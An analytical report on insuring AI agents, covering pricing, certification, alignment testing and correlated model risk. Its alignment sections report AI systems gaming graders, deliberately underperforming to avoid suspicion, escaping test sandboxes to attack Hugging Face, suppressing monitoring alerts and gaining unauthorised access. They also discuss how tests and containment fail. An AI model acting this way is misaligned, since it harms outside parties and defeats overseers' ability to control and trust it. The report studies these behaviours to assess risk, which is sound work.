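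Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from actual coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions managed about 68%. This is accurate enough to help an insurer with thousands of customers, but not nearly accurate enough to keep the error as low as $569.

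In an expert audit, the reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the labels were already visible, which makes agreement more likely. The reviewer fully accepted the explanation for the loss in 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. The audit supports the rules as a reasonable way to classify risky actions but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right.

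The method's most useful result is about preventing losses. Xu and colleagues used 1,000 real coding logs to compare ways of deciding when a human should review or stop an action. Reviews triggered by the risk score reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100, and interrupted 19% of jobs. Reviews triggered by a fixed list of dangerous tools interrupted 26% of jobs and left that average at about $5,000. Better pricing alone didn't change the average, because a premium only moves a loss to someone else.

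The actions in this test were real, but the researchers assigned dollar values to hypothetical losses by rule and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent. If tired reviewers approved most of what they saw, the reduction would be much smaller. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the 72% figure, but it may not hold for payments, since nearly all the evidence comes from programming.

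### Why an agent may need a defined role

Xu and colleagues support their case for insuring only defined roles with a proof about how many past jobs an insurer needs before pricing from logs reliably beats charging everyone the same. If *d* is the number of features that describe a job and Δ measures how much expected losses vary between customers of the same product, the number of jobs needed grows roughly in proportion to

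*d*/Δ².

An insurer that tracks twice as many features needs about twice as many past jobs. If the differences between customers are half as large by this measure, it needs four times as many past jobs. If the invoice agent takes at most 50 steps per job and the insurer records 20 features of each step, then *d*, the number of features, is at most 1,000. An agent that can install new tools and choose its own tasks has no such limit, so last month's jobs may have little in common with next month's.

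The proof leaves open whether general-purpose agents can be insured. An insurer could reduce any log to a few summary numbers, and Xu and colleagues concede that prediction remains possible in principle. But they argue that without a defined role, neither side could tell which activities the premium covers or check why the insurer put a job in a particular risk category. This is a good argument about writing contracts, but insurers already cover company directors, whose work is very open-ended, by charging for rough categories of risk and limiting what they pay. They could do the same for general-purpose agents, though such rough pricing would give operators little reason to improve.

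The invoice firm loses very little by giving its agent a defined role. It can restrict the agent to reading invoices, matching them with orders and paying approved suppliers, and every payment then adds to a record that an insurer can use.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

A small insurer is unlikely to test 300,000 invoices for each applicant, so it may rely on a certificate showing that the agent meets AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. The security specialist Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society.

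AIUC explained how the controls would apply to payments in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The operator would have to show that its agent has transaction limits and can use only approved payment tools, and that software records each tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive payments is a supplementary control, so a certified invoice agent might not have it.

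Outside auditors check the controls. Sensiba, an accredited audit firm, describes a review of the agent's code, settings and logs, followed by thousands of hostile prompts. BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and AIUC's team helps the operator fix the problems it finds. The certificate lasts a year, with technical tests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists separate tests for harmful answers and for answers outside the agent's intended purpose.

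AIUC-1 is more specific about agents than older standards. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards treat hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against them and a minimum score in outside tests, while ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention them. Three of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which they disclose, but anyone can check the comparison against the published standards.

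The testing seems to find real problems. AIUC's founders told The Cognitive Revolution that up to 25% of certain attacks succeed in the first round, and that fixes often reduce the failure rate by 90%. A 90% cut from 25% would still let one attack in 40 succeed. Because the operator has fixed the weaknesses those attacks exposed, repeating the same attacks will make the agent look safer than it is against new ones. Thousands of hostile prompts without a failure would rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, but not one in 100,000.

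Certification can cost more than $100,000 for a large product, which a new invoice firm would struggle to afford. The certificate may also cover less than a client expects. The operator decides which agent and functions to certify, and Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The invoice firm could certify the part that pays bills and leave out the part that updates suppliers' bank details, where the bakery's loss began.

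### One company as author, tester and seller

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The operator pays for certification and chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose debt they rated and inflated many of the ratings. A strict auditor may lose customers to a more lenient one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to letting AI developers choose their own safety auditors, and prefers compulsory liability insurance because insurers would put their own capital at risk.

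AIUC's founders reply that insurance distinguishes their company from a rating agency. Other insurers pay the claims on AIUC's policies, but the founders told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's pay would depend on those insurers' profits. If certified agents caused large losses, AIUC would earn little or nothing from the policies, and insurers would stop working with it. The host, who raised the comparison with rating agencies, has invested in AIUC.

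The reply is convincing only if AIUC earns enough from insurance compared with certification. Suppose it charges an operator $50,000 for a certificate and expects to earn $10,000 on the operator's policy. Refusing the certificate would cost it $60,000, while certifying a bad agent would risk only the $10,000 and some of its reputation. If it expected to earn $200,000 on the policy, certifying a bad agent would risk far more than the certificate fee. AIUC hasn't published its actual figures.

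Some operators may also want the certificate without the insurance. One of AIUC's founders said that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing but only some need insurance. If an operator has no policy, AIUC loses nothing directly when the agent fails, so its position is close to a rating agency's. Underwriters Laboratories, which the founders cite as a model, certified products but didn't sell the insurance on them.

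The overlap does have advantages, since a company that sees both the tests and the claims can learn which tests predict losses and revise the standard to match. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can also make customers take specific precautions. The insurers that pay the claims could protect themselves by hiring their own testers to recheck a sample of certified agents. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testing companies or methods could lead to "correlated false confidence", and said that a certificate should never replace an institution's own judgment.

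### Different models, changing models

An insurer can't assume that leading models are equally reliable. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to make different companies' models reproduce copyrighted texts. The results varied widely among models of similar age and ability, and most of the difference seemed to come from the companies' safeguards.

Models can also differ in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, which isn't the same as how often they are wrong. Suppose every guess is wrong. A model that knows 900 answers out of 1,000 and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 60 wrong answers. A model that knows only 500 and guesses on 4% of the rest gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer 480 questions. The bakery would lose less money with the second model but would have to handle many more invoices itself. An insurer should therefore set the price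 by testing the whole agent, including what it does when it is unsure, rather than by the model's name.

The model can also change after the insurer has set the price. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the length of tasks coding agents can complete without human help was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The figure covers only coding agents and doesn't measure how reliably an agent handles invoices. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes on the same invoices, but the operator may be tempted to let a more capable agent do more, such as negotiating with suppliers or paying larger bills without approval.

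Each new model also makes earlier tests less relevant. If the provider updated its model four times a year and the insurer wanted 300,000 fresh trials each time, the agent would handle more test invoices than real ones. It would take less work to run the old and new versions on the same invoices and examine only those they treat differently. This would quickly reveal new mistakes, but not mistakes that both versions make.

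AIUC recommends retesting after any important change, including changes to the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions, or to the limit above which a human must approve a payment. It accepts that testers can usually limit the retest to the parts a change affects. This rule is better than a fixed schedule, under which a model update the day after a quarterly test could go unexamined for three months, but it works only if the insurer finds out about the change.

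### Usage data from the model provider

Some insurers of commercial vehicles collect data on how customers drive. Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to get similar data from model providers on how customers use AI, such as which model version a customer uses, how many requests it sends, whether safety filters are on and how often the agent tries to move money.

The data would be most useful for measuring exposure. Suppose the invoice firm expects 200,000 payments when it applies for cover, but new clients bring the total to a million. An insurer that relies on the application will collect a fifth of the premium it needs. Such shortfalls could be common, because AIUC's partners report that use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation. With up-to-date payment counts, the insurer could charge five cents per payment instead of guessing the total a year ahead. Light users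 would no longer subsidise heavy ones, which would reduce adverse selection.

Provider data could also show the insurer risky changes, such as the firm switching to a different model, turning off a filter or starting to use a customer-service agent to give financial advice. If the data included the agent's full sequence of actions, the insurer could check whether the agent still waited for human approval when required.

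But a provider can't usually see whether a payment was a mistake. It might see the agent request a $7,500 transfer to an account, but not that the account belonged to a fraudster. Usage data can therefore supply the exposure in the pricing formula but not, by itself, the probability of failure.

Providers also have reasons not to cooperate. The data could include the bakery's confidential accounts and the invoice firm's private instructions to its agent. Records of a model's expensive mistakes could help an insurer recover its money from the provider. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have no provider to ask. Trout and colleagues describe these partnerships as a later stage of the market, so insurers can't yet rely on them.

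An insurer would learn more from the invoice firm's records. These could show the email the agent received, the account it chose, any human approval and whether the payment later turned out to be wrong. AIUC advises keeping such records instead of relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not match how it reached its decision. At a million payments a year, the firm would have 300,000 real cases in less than four months, many more than most testers could invent. The insurer could check the firm's payment totals against the provider's usage data, and its list of mistakes against clients' bank statements. The firm then couldn't lower its premium by leaving out payments or mistakes.

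## Can an underwriter tell whether an AI agent is aligned?

The invoice firm's records show what its agent did with past invoices. An insurer also needs to know what the agent will do in new situations, or when nobody is checking. For an underwriter, an agent is aligned if it pursues what its client and operator want, even when nobody is testing it.

A misaligned agent can be very competent. Suppose the firm trains its agent with an automatic checker that gives a point for every invoice matched to an order. An unreliable agent loses points when it misreads invoices, but a misaligned one might discover that the checker accepts any plausible order number and start inventing numbers for invoices that have no order. It would score very well, and the firm would find the invented numbers only when an accountant looked for the orders.

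Misread invoices usually cost a few thousand dollars each and happen often enough for an insurer to count them. Misalignment may cost nothing for years and then cause a very large loss in a situation that no test included, such as the first time the agent can raise its own payment limit. For a $10 million loss, a 1% annual chance adds $100,000 to the fair premium, and a 0.01% chance adds $1,000. An insurer has almost no past losses of this kind to help it choose between those figures. It also has no settled theory to rely on. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, researchers who provoke misaligned behaviour in experiments can't fully explain it or confidently prevent it.

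### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose 2% of agents are misaligned, and an insurer's alignment test passes 95% of the aligned ones. The misaligned agents have learned to please whoever grades them, so 98% of them pass. The chance that an agent is misaligned, given that it passed, is

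(0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 2.1%.

The insurer has learned nothing useful from the test. If only 10% of misaligned agents could pass, a pass would reduce the agent's chance of being misaligned to 0.2%. So the value of the test depends on how often misaligned agents fail it, which nobody knows.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies how models come to seek high scores from graders. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model that seeks high scores acts just like one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards that behaviour.

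To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of the same model, each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding job in which it had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
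|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version would look honest to an insurer whose test obviously rewarded honesty. But it would be a bad agent to put in charge of payments if it concluded that the firm's software rewarded closing invoices quickly.

The percentages come from versions of an older model that had received no safety training, so they don't describe the models that operators rent today. The trend towards siding with the grader was also stronger on some tasks than others. But safety training may not remove the problem, because a model can respond to it by updating its picture of what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues also show models that recognised a test of this tendency and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. They cite another case from Anthropic's documentation, in which a Claude Mythos model got hold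 of a test's answers without permission and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Insurers could make matters worse by rewarding good scores on a fixed test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models directly on cases resembling one alignment test. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. If an insurer gave a discount for passing a published test, some providers would train on similar cases, and the discount would soon be very weak evidence of alignment. The insurer would do better to keep part of the test secret and change it often.

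### What reviewers with more access found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed published arguments that a developer's models are safe enough. It divides the case for low risk from misalignment into eight claims. It argues, for instance, that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from narrower misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

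Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

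An insurer should be uneasy about that reasoning even though it agrees with the conclusion, because limited capability protects it only until the next model is released, which may be partway through the policy year.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR has since had far more access to study a different question, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the non-public evidence as open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so an insurer reading the published version has to accept much of it without seeing the evidence.

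The invoice firm's insurer would have much less evidence than either team. It could send the agent test invoices and read the firm's logs, but the firm only rents the model and has no access to the provider's training records. An insurer covering the provider could ask for more, though it would need specialists to interpret what it received.

An insurer could add evidence from agents doing real work, which would be a useful check on test results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an earlier review of a different model, relied partly on weeks of public use without a serious incident. An insurer covering thousands of operators would hear about failures that neither METR nor the provider sees, including small ones that never reach the press. This evidence would accumulate slowly, and it would miss any loss that an agent had hidden.

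Insurers would have to examine AI risk more closely than many seem to now. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys may cover different firms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some underwriters are too optimistic.

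### The Hugging Face break-in as a claim

In July 2026, agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted the answers to the test, and METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored, but in either case they harmed an outsider while trying to do well on an evaluation.

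The direct victims were Hugging Face and the owners of five customer datasets that the agents accessed. Hugging Face found no effect on other datasets, models or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An insurance claim would probably begin with Hugging Face's own cyber policy, if it had one. To Hugging Face, this was an ordinary hack, since an outsider entered its systems without permission. Its insurer might still check whether the policy's definition of an attacker includes software acting without human instruction.

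After paying, that insurer could try to recover its money from OpenAI, and the dataset owners could make their own claims if they had suffered a loss. OpenAI would be a much easier target than the operator of the invoice agent. It has the money to pay, and because it both built the models and ran the test, nobody would have to divide the blame between an operator and a model provider. Hugging Face would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. It could point to OpenAI's report of August 26, which acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them.

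In the first big lawsuit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

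California is asking for court orders, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits, not damages. Much of this is outside the usual scope of liability insurance. The penalties would also be very hard to price, because they are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of the 700 attacking agents, the two defendants would owe $3.5 million in total. If it instead counted one for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion.

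### Accident or intended act?

Insurance is meant for accidents, and two of Leung and colleagues' six tests of whether a risk is insurable reflect this. The loss should be a matter of chance, and it should not result from an intentional act. The attack on Hugging Face does not look accidental, since it lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together.

However, the usual exclusion applies to harm that the policyholder expected or intended. OpenAI is the policyholder, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. If an employee deliberately steals from a client, a liability policy can sometimes cover an employer who was only careless in supervising the employee. The same reasoning should apply to an AI agent.

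An insurer could cite the Air Canada decision against this, but the argument seems weak. The tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as a separate entity, so the insurer could argue that a company's agent is part of the company and that its deliberate acts are the company's own. But although Air Canada had to answer for what its chatbot told a customer, nobody concluded that the airline had meant to deceive anyone. If courts did accept the argument, operators would lose cover for the losses they understand least.

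The word "expected" gives the insurer a better chance. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability alone shouldn't defeat a claim, because carelessness usually means ignoring a foreseeable danger, and a policy that excluded all foreseeable harm would cover very little. But Xinhua also reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If many of them happened before July, an insurer could argue that OpenAI knew another was coming.

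OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to the complaint. An underwriter relying on public information would have known of about a third of them at most. If an insurer had asked about such incidents on an application form and received an incomplete answer, it might have grounds to cancel the policy.

Further incidents will make it harder for companies to claim that an agent's behaviour was unexpected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Mythos 5 access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. A company that repeated the same set-up now would find it hard to argue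 to its insurer that similar behaviour was unexpected.

The invoice firm can deal with much of this uncertainty by negotiating the policy's wording before a loss. The policy could treat an agent's act as intended only if a person at the firm ordered it or knew it was about to happen. Without such a clause, the firm's liability insurer and a fidelity insurer could both refuse to pay. If the agent concealed a duplicate payment from the bakery, the liability insurer might call the act deliberate, while the fidelity insurer might say that it covers only dishonesty by people.

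### Pricing what the agent is able to do

An insurer can avoid much of the problem by limiting the damage that a misaligned agent could cause. Suppose the bank's software stops the invoice agent once it has paid out $50,000 across all clients, and keeps it stopped until an employee reviews the payments. The insurer thinks the chance that the agent will turn against its clients could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten each year.

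| Most the agent could take | Expected yearly loss at 1 in 10,000 | Expected yearly loss at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $50,000 | $5 | $5,000 |

The insurer knows equally little about the agent in both rows, but with the cap it can charge for the worst case and still offer a price the firm can pay. Sureties do something similar when they limit a new builder to small jobs. An insurer can also require complete logs, outside audits and regular attempts to make the agent misbehave. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should encourage or require a structured technical investigation after a major loss, before they settle the claim. None of these measures requires anyone to determine the model's goals.

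The objection is that such a premium measures containment, meaning the barriers around the agent, and doesn't change the agent's alignment. Anthropic made a similar distinction after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An insurer's conditions could have dealt with the security failure, but both alignment problems would have remained in the model and could have appeared wherever the barriers were weaker.

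The barriers can fail. In four of the Claude incidents, a configuration mistake connected a test environment built by an outside partner to the open internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. A misaligned agent may also attack the barriers. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The invoice firm's payment cap should therefore be in the bank's system, which the agent cannot alter. If the agent could change its own cap, the $50,000 row in the table would be wrong.

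A search of an agent's logs can miss serious incidents if it doesn't cover all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another set of transcripts that involved internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If the developer missed an incident in its own files, an insurer that relies on the logs an operator hands over could miss one too. Claude might also fail to report its own misconduct, though no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts in a few weeks.

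Containment gives model providers little reason to improve alignment. If two models work behind the same $50,000 cap, the insurer will charge nearly the same for both, even if one provider has spent far more on alignment. Operators will also want to loosen the limits, since an agent that stops every $50,000 is a nuisance to a growing business. Containment is still worth having for the bakery, because a cap limits its loss whether the agent misread an invoice or deceived the owner.

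### Auditors with access to the developer

Someone other than the insurer could examine the model. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of leading AI developers, wants auditors to check developers' safety claims using non-public information. It proposes several levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. Four of its staff helped write the paper by Trout and colleagues, which recommends accrediting outside auditors and letting insurers use their reports. A provider might open its files to one trusted auditor even if it would refuse hundreds of insurers. One audit of a model could also help insurers price cover for every operator that rents it.

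Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that the field is ready for alignment audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that an auditor needs standard claims to verify, and AI companies don't make them. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra would rather see the evidence made public, because researchers can't develop safety standards from judgments they can't examine.

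Cotra's objection is a strong reason for insurers not to give a large discount to an operator whose model an auditor has called aligned. It is a weaker objection to audits of things that an auditor can verify today, such as who can change a payment cap, whether the logs are complete and how many times a developer has lost control of its agents. Before OpenAI's insurers set a price, an auditor with the right access could have told them about the incidents missing from the public count, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

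## Does dependence on a few models make the risk uninsurable?

If an auditor misses a flaw in a popular model, all the operators that rent it could suffer losses in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk. It is a serious concern for AI agents because, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for models that businesses rent.

### What makes a risk uninsurable

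Insurers and economists often judge a new risk by eight criteria Berliner set out in 1982. These cover whether losses happen by chance, how often they happen, their average size, the largest possible loss, what the buyer knows that the insurer doesn't, the premium, the limits on cover, and whether public policy allows the insurance. Leung and colleagues use a shorter version with six tests, including independence, which means that a loss for one policyholder should not make a loss for another more likely.

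They judge that false statements by a single company's AI pass all six tests, but that the failure of a model shared by thousands of companies does not, because the losses aren't independent, the total has no clear upper bound, and the premium would be more than companies would pay. They seem too pessimistic about the upper bound, because policy limits cap what an insurer owes. For example, a thousand policies that each pay at most $1 million a year can't cost the insurer more than $1 billion a year in claims.

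An insurer can usually cover correlated losses if it charges a high enough premium. In practice, a risk is uninsurable when that premium is more than buyers will pay, so insurability depends on how much correlation adds to the premium.

### How correlation raises the premium

Suppose *n* operators buy the same policy. Let σ² be the variance of one operator's yearly claims, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two operators' claims, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average claim is

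σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρσ².

As the insurer adds policies, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ². Selling more policies therefore averages out independent losses but not shared ones.

If 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, their insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, even a 1-in-200 year, which European regulators use as the standard for insurers' capital, costs only about $19 million, less than twice the average.

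Now suppose that half of this risk comes from a shared fault that occurs once a century on average and affects half the operators. Each occurrence costs $500 million, which averages $5 million a year. Independent mistakes cost another $5 million a year, so expected annual losses are still $10 million. But losses in a 1-in-200 year are now about $500 million.

The insurer needs enough capital to survive such a year, and its investors want a return on that money. If they want 10%, and the insurer's other expenses are left aside, the total premium is

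expected loss + 10% × (cost of a 1-in-200 year − expected loss).

Total annual premiums come to $10.9 million, or about $11,000 per operator, if claims are independent, and $59 million, or $59,000 per operator, with the shared fault. Claims still average $10,000 per operator a year, and the other $49,000 pays for capital that sits unused in almost every year. The invoice firm, whose product earns $50,000 a year before losses, could not afford the $59,000 premium.

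In this example ρ is about 0.25. Xu and colleagues express the same limit as *q*(1 − *q*)*D*², where *q* is the chance of the fault and *D* is the difference between the average claim in a year with the fault and in a year without it. With *q* at 1% and *D* at $500,000, the standard deviation of the average claim (the square root of its variance) never falls below about $50,000, however many policies the insurer sells, while the average claim is $10,000.

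A 1-in-200 standard can also hide the problem. If the fault occurred once in 250 years and independent mistakes kept expected losses the same, the insurer would need only about $18 million to meet it. The insurer would charge about $11,000 per operator, look well run for decades, and then go bankrupt when the fault occurred, much as the bond insurer Ambac did when house prices fell.

### Why a larger pool may not form

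The $59,000 premium is based on an insurer that holds capital for AI agents alone. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes can use the same capital for all three, because catastrophic losses from more than one of them are unlikely in the same year. Suppose it covers ten unrelated risks, each with 1,000 policyholders and the same pattern of losses. At most one catastrophe occurs in 99.6% of years, so little more than $500 million in capital can protect 10,000 policyholders instead of 1,000, and the premium falls to about $15,000. A large reinsurer may therefore be able to cover losses that look uninsurable to a small specialist.

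Diversification protects a reinsurer only if its risks are unrelated. Many older cyber and professional liability policies still cover AI losses without mentioning AI, so one faulty model could cause claims in several parts of a reinsurer's business at once.

Insurers may also fail to share the risk even when they could. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that this can happen when extreme losses are fairly likely (heavy tails) and an insurer can lose no more than its own capital.

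Suppose each of many insurers has $100 million and covers a different risk with a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. Each has a 1% chance of going bankrupt. If two of them split both risks equally, either catastrophe costs each of them $500 million and bankrupts both, so sharing doubles their chance of bankruptcy to 2%. If 50 insurers share 50 such risks, each catastrophe costs each insurer only $20 million, and the chance of bankruptcy falls well below 0.1%. Every insurer would be safer in the large pool, but no pair of insurers has a reason to start one. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might have to coordinate the pool.

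*The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a study of hurricane and earthquake cover, gives some reason for concern. It finds that most insurers historically bought little reinsurance against the largest events, even though this protection should, in theory, be the most valuable. Reinsurance was also expensive compared with expected losses, especially after a catastrophe. Insurers of AI agents would probably pay more than the $15,000 example suggests.

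Buyers can cause the market to fail too. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that when customers know their claims are correlated, raising a low price can increase demand. One explanation is that customers doubt an insurer charging so little could pay everyone at once. If the insurer in the example held only $19 million when the shared fault occurred, it could pay less than four cents per dollar claimed, so an operator would be right to refuse its policy even at $11,000.

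### What different operators' agents share

The example assumed that a fault would hit half of all operators. If the three large providers had equal shares of their 80%, a fault at one of them would hit about 27% of operators, which is still a lot for one fault. If such faults were frequent enough to keep expected losses at $10 million, the 1-in-200 year would cost about $275 million and the premium would be about $37,000. Splitting the market among more providers would reduce the premium further.

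A change to a model can cause trouble even without a technical mistake. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues cite this as a subtle kind of shared failure. A similar change might make an invoice agent more willing to believe a stranger who says a supplier has changed banks. If the change were withdrawn after a week, an agent that makes a million payments a year would already have made about 19,000 payments under it.

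An operator can avoid some surprises by renting a fixed version of a model, but the provider may eventually retire it. Everyone who used that version would then have to switch at around the same time.

Agents can share more than a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud computing on which agents run. Many also depend on the same tools and payment platforms. For instance, researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Two invoice firms with different models could still lose money on the same day if they sent payments through the same faulty platform.

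A court can also cause correlated losses without any technical failure. If one ruling made operators liable for every payment their agents sent to a fraudster, losses that insurers had expected clients to bear would become claims on thousands of policies. One-year policies let insurers adjust more quickly than they could in the 1980s, but the ruling might still apply to policies they had already sold.

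### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading policies across providers helps less if their models fail in the same situations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. Competition between providers may therefore not make their models' mistakes more varied.

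Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all of them, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. A fraudster could benefit from the same pattern, because a forged invoice that fools one agent would be more likely to fool others.

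The correlation depends heavily on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.24 between different models that judged other models' answers. Neither figure covers invoices, so an insurer would need to measure the correlation for that task.

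These figures can't simply replace ρ in the premium formula, because they measure mistakes across questions, not claims across years. Suppose two agents misread the same hundred handwritten invoices every year. Their errors are highly correlated, but each agent's losses are steady and easy to price. The insurer has a very bad year only when something changes for many agents at once, such as a faulty update or a new kind of fraud. Shared weaknesses then determine how many agents the change affects.

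Following the majority answer of several models didn't prevent such mistakes in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An invoice firm could therefore pay automatically only when every model agreed and send the rest to an employee. Few shared mistakes would get through, although the employee might have many invoices to check.

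A backup model is more useful if it behaves differently from the main one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how different 38 models were by how well their answers compressed together, since texts with similar patterns compress better as a pair. They then tested the models on ten sets of unrelated questions. Beyond what chance would produce, the most different pairs shared wrong answers about half as often as the most similar pairs.

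The correction for chance excludes mistakes that nearly every model tends to make, but an insurer would still have to pay for those. The method is therefore better for choosing a backup than for estimating total losses. It is still more informative than the provider's name, because models from different companies can fail together, as Tieman and Markou note.

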